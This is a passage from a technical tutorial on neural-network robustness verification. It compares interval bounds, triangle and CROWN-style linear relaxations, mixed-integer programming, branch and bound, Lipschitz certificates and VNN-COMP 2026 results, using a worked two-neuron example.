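This is positive for every r below 13/6 ≈ 2.167, so one pass certifies a radius of 2.167, compared with 1 for the one-region certificate and 2.5 for the exact radius. The intervals fall short of 2.5 because they allow x₁ and x₂ to both equal r, which is possible in a square but not in a disc. The result therefore equals the exact ℓ∞ radius.

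In deeper networks, intervals also lose the relations between neurons. If two neurons both output x₁ + 10 and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true difference is always 0, but intervals allow any value from −2r to 2r.

### The triangle relaxation

Linear relaxations preserve many of these relations because they bound each neuron's output by linear functions of its pre-activation instead of by constants. For an unstable neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 everywhere in the ball, the smallest convex set containing the graph of y = ReLU(z) is the triangle

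y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true graph runs along the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle is slack. The slack is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows outputs up to −ul/(u − l).

For the ball of radius 2.5 around the origin, the upper sides of the triangles for h₁ and h₂ give the bound g ≥ 2.25 − 1.3x₁ − 0.4x₂, which LayerCert used earlier to restrict its search. At (2.5, 0) the true margin is 0, but this bound is −1. h₂ is off at that point, but its triangle allows an output of 0.25, which the margin multiplies by 4. This accounts for the whole difference, because h₁ is at the top of its range, where its triangle adds no error.

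For a general r between 2 and 6, the smallest value of the relaxed margin over the ball is

8.5 − 2.5r − √((1.5r − 0.5)² + (2r − 4)²),

which reaches 0 at r = 2.24. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies 2.24, slightly more than intervals.

In a larger network, the relaxation is even looser because it treats each neuron separately, which allows combinations of outputs that no input produces. The bounds l and u for later layers also come from relaxations of earlier layers, so errors accumulate with depth.

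Minimising the margin over all the triangles is a linear program when the ball is an ℓ∞ ball. Solving it is slow for large networks, so most methods use a looser bound that is faster to compute. Wong and Kolter use the program's dual. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, replaces the triangle with the strip between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), which gives a closed formula for any ℓp ball. On larger networks, its certificates were within 35% of those from linear programming, and usually within about 10%, and it was 33 to 14,000 times faster.

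CROWN allows the lower line to have a different slope from the upper one. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU's graph, and the choice affects the certificate. At the point (1.1, 4), the network predicts the other class, so we need to prove that g stays negative, which requires a lower bound on h₁. The ℓ2 certificates for different slopes are:

| Lower line for h₁ | Certificate at (1.1, 4) |
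|---|---|
| Slope 1 | 1.163 |
| Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l) | 1.20 |
| Slope 0 | 1.237 |

The last value is the exact radius, and the one-region certificate at this point is only 0.1. A later version, α-CROWN, tightens the bound by optimizing the slopes with gradient ascent.

Better slopes cannot remove all of the slack. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which solving the triangle relaxation exactly closed little of the gap between Wong and Kolter's bound and the exact answer. Researchers call this the convex relaxation barrier. Relaxing several neurons jointly can get past it, but this takes more computation.

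### Why one region usually certifies less

If the radius of the ball is below d_B, every neuron is stable, so a linear relaxation in the same norm reproduces the region's affine function exactly. If d_B is smaller than d_D and the radius grows slightly beyond d_B, at least one neuron becomes unstable. Its triangle is very thin at first, because its height cannot exceed the smaller of u and −l, so the lower bound on the margin falls only slightly and stays positive for some distance beyond d_B.

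Linear relaxations such as Fast-Lin and CROWN always certify at least as large a radius as a single region does, and a strictly larger one whenever d_B < d_D. This matches the averages that Croce and colleagues reported, in which Wong and Kolter's relaxation was never below the one-region certificate.

The difference is greatest when the neuron with the nearest boundary has little effect on the output. Adding the neuron ReLU(x₂ + 0.1), with an outgoing weight of −0.01, to the example cuts the one-region certificate from 1 to 0.1. The triangle relaxation multiplies the new neuron's slack by 0.01, so the relaxation's certificate drops only from 2.24 to about 2.237.

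If no neuron becomes unstable before the ball reaches the decision plane, then d_D ≤ d_B and both methods give the exact radius. Using one region is then the better choice because it needs no trial radius, whereas we have to recompute a relaxation for each radius we test. One region can also certify a larger radius than interval bounds, which may be loose even when every neuron is stable. It can do the same against a linear relaxation if it uses the pixel range and the relaxation does not.

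The comparison also changes if the search continues past the first region. On networks with three to five wide hidden layers, such a search by Fromherz and colleagues certified larger radii on average than Fast-Lin, but it took far longer.

### Splitting only on unstable neurons

If a relaxation fails to prove that a network is robust within a given radius, the network may or may not be robust there. Complete verifiers determine which by considering separately the cases where an unstable neuron is on and where it is off.

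Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the triangle relaxation and removes its slack by fixing a at 0 or 1 for unstable neurons, the only ones that need this variable.

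Tight bounds l and u therefore save a lot of work by proving more neurons stable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with intervals, then solve linear programs only for neurons whose state is undecided. On an MNIST network with about 4,800 ReLUs, trained with Wong and Kolter's method, their solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and it explored no search nodes for at least half of the images. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of only those in the ball, the average number of nodes rose from 1.9 to 650 and the average time to 58 seconds. The method handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, but robust training had made many of them stable.

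Branch and bound makes the same splits but uses fast linear bounds for each case, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases in parallel. In the example, take any radius r below 2.5 that the triangle relaxation cannot prove and split on h₂:

- If h₂ is off, its slack disappears, and the lower bound on the margin is 5 − 2r, which is positive.
- If h₂ is on, it equals x₂ − 2, and the lower bound on the margin is at least 0.73.

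Two cases are enough, whereas GeoCert visits four regions with distance ordering. The neuron h₁ is still unstable in both, but its slack is too small to matter.

The order of the splits affects how many cases we have to check. If we split on h₁ first at r = 2.5, the case where h₁ is on has a lower bound of −1.10, so we have to split that case on h₂ as well. In large networks, a poor choice of neurons can multiply the number of cases many times over.

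### Splitting the input, or ignoring regions altogether

A verifier can also cut the input set into pieces and relax the network on each one. If we cut the ball along x₂ = 2, interval bounds alone prove robustness at every radius below 2.5, because h₂ is off in the lower piece, and in the upper piece x₁ cannot exceed √(r² − 4), which keeps h₁ small.

This example is unusually favourable because the cut coincides with a switching line. In general, halving each of d inputs once produces 2^d pieces, which is 32 for a network with five inputs and far too many for an image. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

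Lipschitz certificates need no information about regions. They divide the margin at the input by a Lipschitz bound L, such as the product of the weight matrices' norms. That product is 6 in the example, so the certified radius at the origin is only 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Weng and colleagues found in experiments that certificates from such products were often close to 0 for deep networks.

Bounding the gradient only inside the ball gives a better result. Within distance 2 of the origin h₂ is off, so the gradient's length is at most 2 and the certificate is 4/2 = 2. For the same input, the methods compare as follows:

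| Method | ℓ2 certificate at the origin |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz, product of norms | 0.67 |
| One region | 1 |
| Lipschitz, gradient bounded inside the ball | 2 |
| Intervals | 2.167 |
| Triangle relaxation | 2.24 |
| Triangle relaxation with one split | 2.5 (exact) |

Lipschitz bounds also work for smooth activation functions, and they are most useful for networks designed to have a small L.

### Results from the verification competition

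The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers each year on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The reports on the 2025 and 2026 competitions both describe the best tools as converging on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, which extends CROWN with branch and bound, won both years.

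The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and 13 competing tools. Six of them show how the approaches compare:

| Place | Tool | Approach | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Several relaxations with branch and bound | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Set-based bounds, splitting inputs or neurons | 2,679 |
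| 4 | NeuralSAT | Logical search over neuron states, with bounds | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | An attack and linear bounds, no splitting | 1,551 |
| 11 | nnenum | Set propagation, splitting where neurons switch | 1,378 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately simple baseline, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives some idea of what splitting adds. SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because some benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN can verify. On a malware-classification benchmark without such a filter, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

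None of the region searches described earlier took part. The entrant most similar to them is nnenum, which passes the whole input set through the network layer by layer. It tries coarse approximations first, and if those fail, it cuts the set where neurons switch. If it has to cut at every switch, the resulting pieces are the activation regions inside the input set.

In 2026, nnenum tied for first place on two easy benchmarks, where most tools solved every instance. The networks in one approximate an aircraft controller with four inputs, and those in the other predict the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 inputs. On fully connected image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, nnenum solved 12% of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved 84%.

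The overall score understates nnenum's performance. Each incorrect answer deducts as many points as 15 correct answers add, and nnenum received 54 such penalties on a sentence-classification benchmark where it solved 78% of the instances. The scoring penalizes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs.

The largest verified network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The results on residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters are more informative. With 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances for CIFAR-100 and 88.5% for TinyImageNet.

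Nearly all of the properties in VNN-COMP concern boxes, which include ℓ∞ balls. It therefore gives strong evidence about yes/no questions in ℓ∞ but little about ℓ2 radii, which GeoCert and Fast Geometric Projections were mainly used for.

### Which method to use

The cheapest methods settle many inputs, so it makes sense to run them first.

1. **Compute d_B and d_D.** If d_D ≤ d_B, the radius is exact. If the question is whether a given radius r is safe and the certificate is at least r, the answer is yes. Skip this step for networks with attention or smooth activation functions.
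2. **Run an attack.** A label change within r settles a yes/no question. If a radius is wanted, the attack provides an upper bound.
3. **Compute a linear relaxation in the required norm.** For a radius, repeat it at different values of r. Fast-Lin took tens of seconds on one processor core for networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons. Stop if the gap to the attack is small enough.
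4. **Use a complete method on the remaining inputs**, chosen from the table below.

| Problem | Method to try |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball or box, medium or large network | Branch and bound on neurons |
| Up to about six inputs | Branch and bound on inputs |
| Few unstable neurons | Mixed-integer programming |
| ℓ2 radius, up to about 100 hidden neurons | LayerCert or GeoCert |
| Yes/no in ℓ2, small radius or large regions | Fast Geometric Projections |

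These size limits are rough, because training can affect the number of unstable neurons more than the architecture does. If no complete method finishes in the time available, the radius from the relaxation is still a valid certificate.

Complete verifiers usually return only yes or no for a given radius, but bisection can turn those results into a radius. If the relaxation certifies a radius of 2.24 and an attack succeeds at 3, seven more checks narrow the radius to within 0.01. But any check may time out, and then it provides no information. A region search that times out keeps the radius it has reached, which is its main practical advantage on small networks.

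### Reading a published certificate

A radius is hard to interpret without its norm and the scale of the inputs. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 for pixels between 0 and 1 is the same as a radius of 2 for pixels between 0 and 255. On a 784-pixel image, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, even though it covers some images at an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

The inputs a proof covers may also differ from the inputs that matter. In the sentence-classification benchmark of VNN-COMP, a language model converts each sentence into a vector, and the verifier checks a box around the vectors of reworded versions. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box.

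Some reported guarantees, such as the CLEVER score, are estimates. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entrant, declares a property proven when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes these results as unsound. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, and 437 when they accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

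Timeouts can make two networks impossible to rank. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CNN | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wider version | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, since any image that timed out could be robust. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one may be more robust.

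### Large certificates far from the data

A certificate proves that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. Far from the training data, a certificate can be very large even though nobody has checked the network's predictions there.

The network has finitely many linear regions and each is convex, so a point moving away from the data in a straight line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. Almost no direction is parallel to a switching hyperplane or decision plane, so the point's distance to each of them almost always grows linearly from then on. The one-region certificate therefore grows without limit, and so does the exact radius.

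In the example network, the point (−t, −t) lies in region A for every positive t, with d_B = t + 1 and d_D = t + 4, so the certificate is t + 1. At (−100, −100) it is 101, compared with 1 at the origin. A system that used certificate size to measure confidence would therefore assign far more confidence to the prediction at (−100, −100) than to the one at the origin. For images, pixel limits prevent the certificate from growing without bound, but a large certificate is still not evidence that the label is correct.
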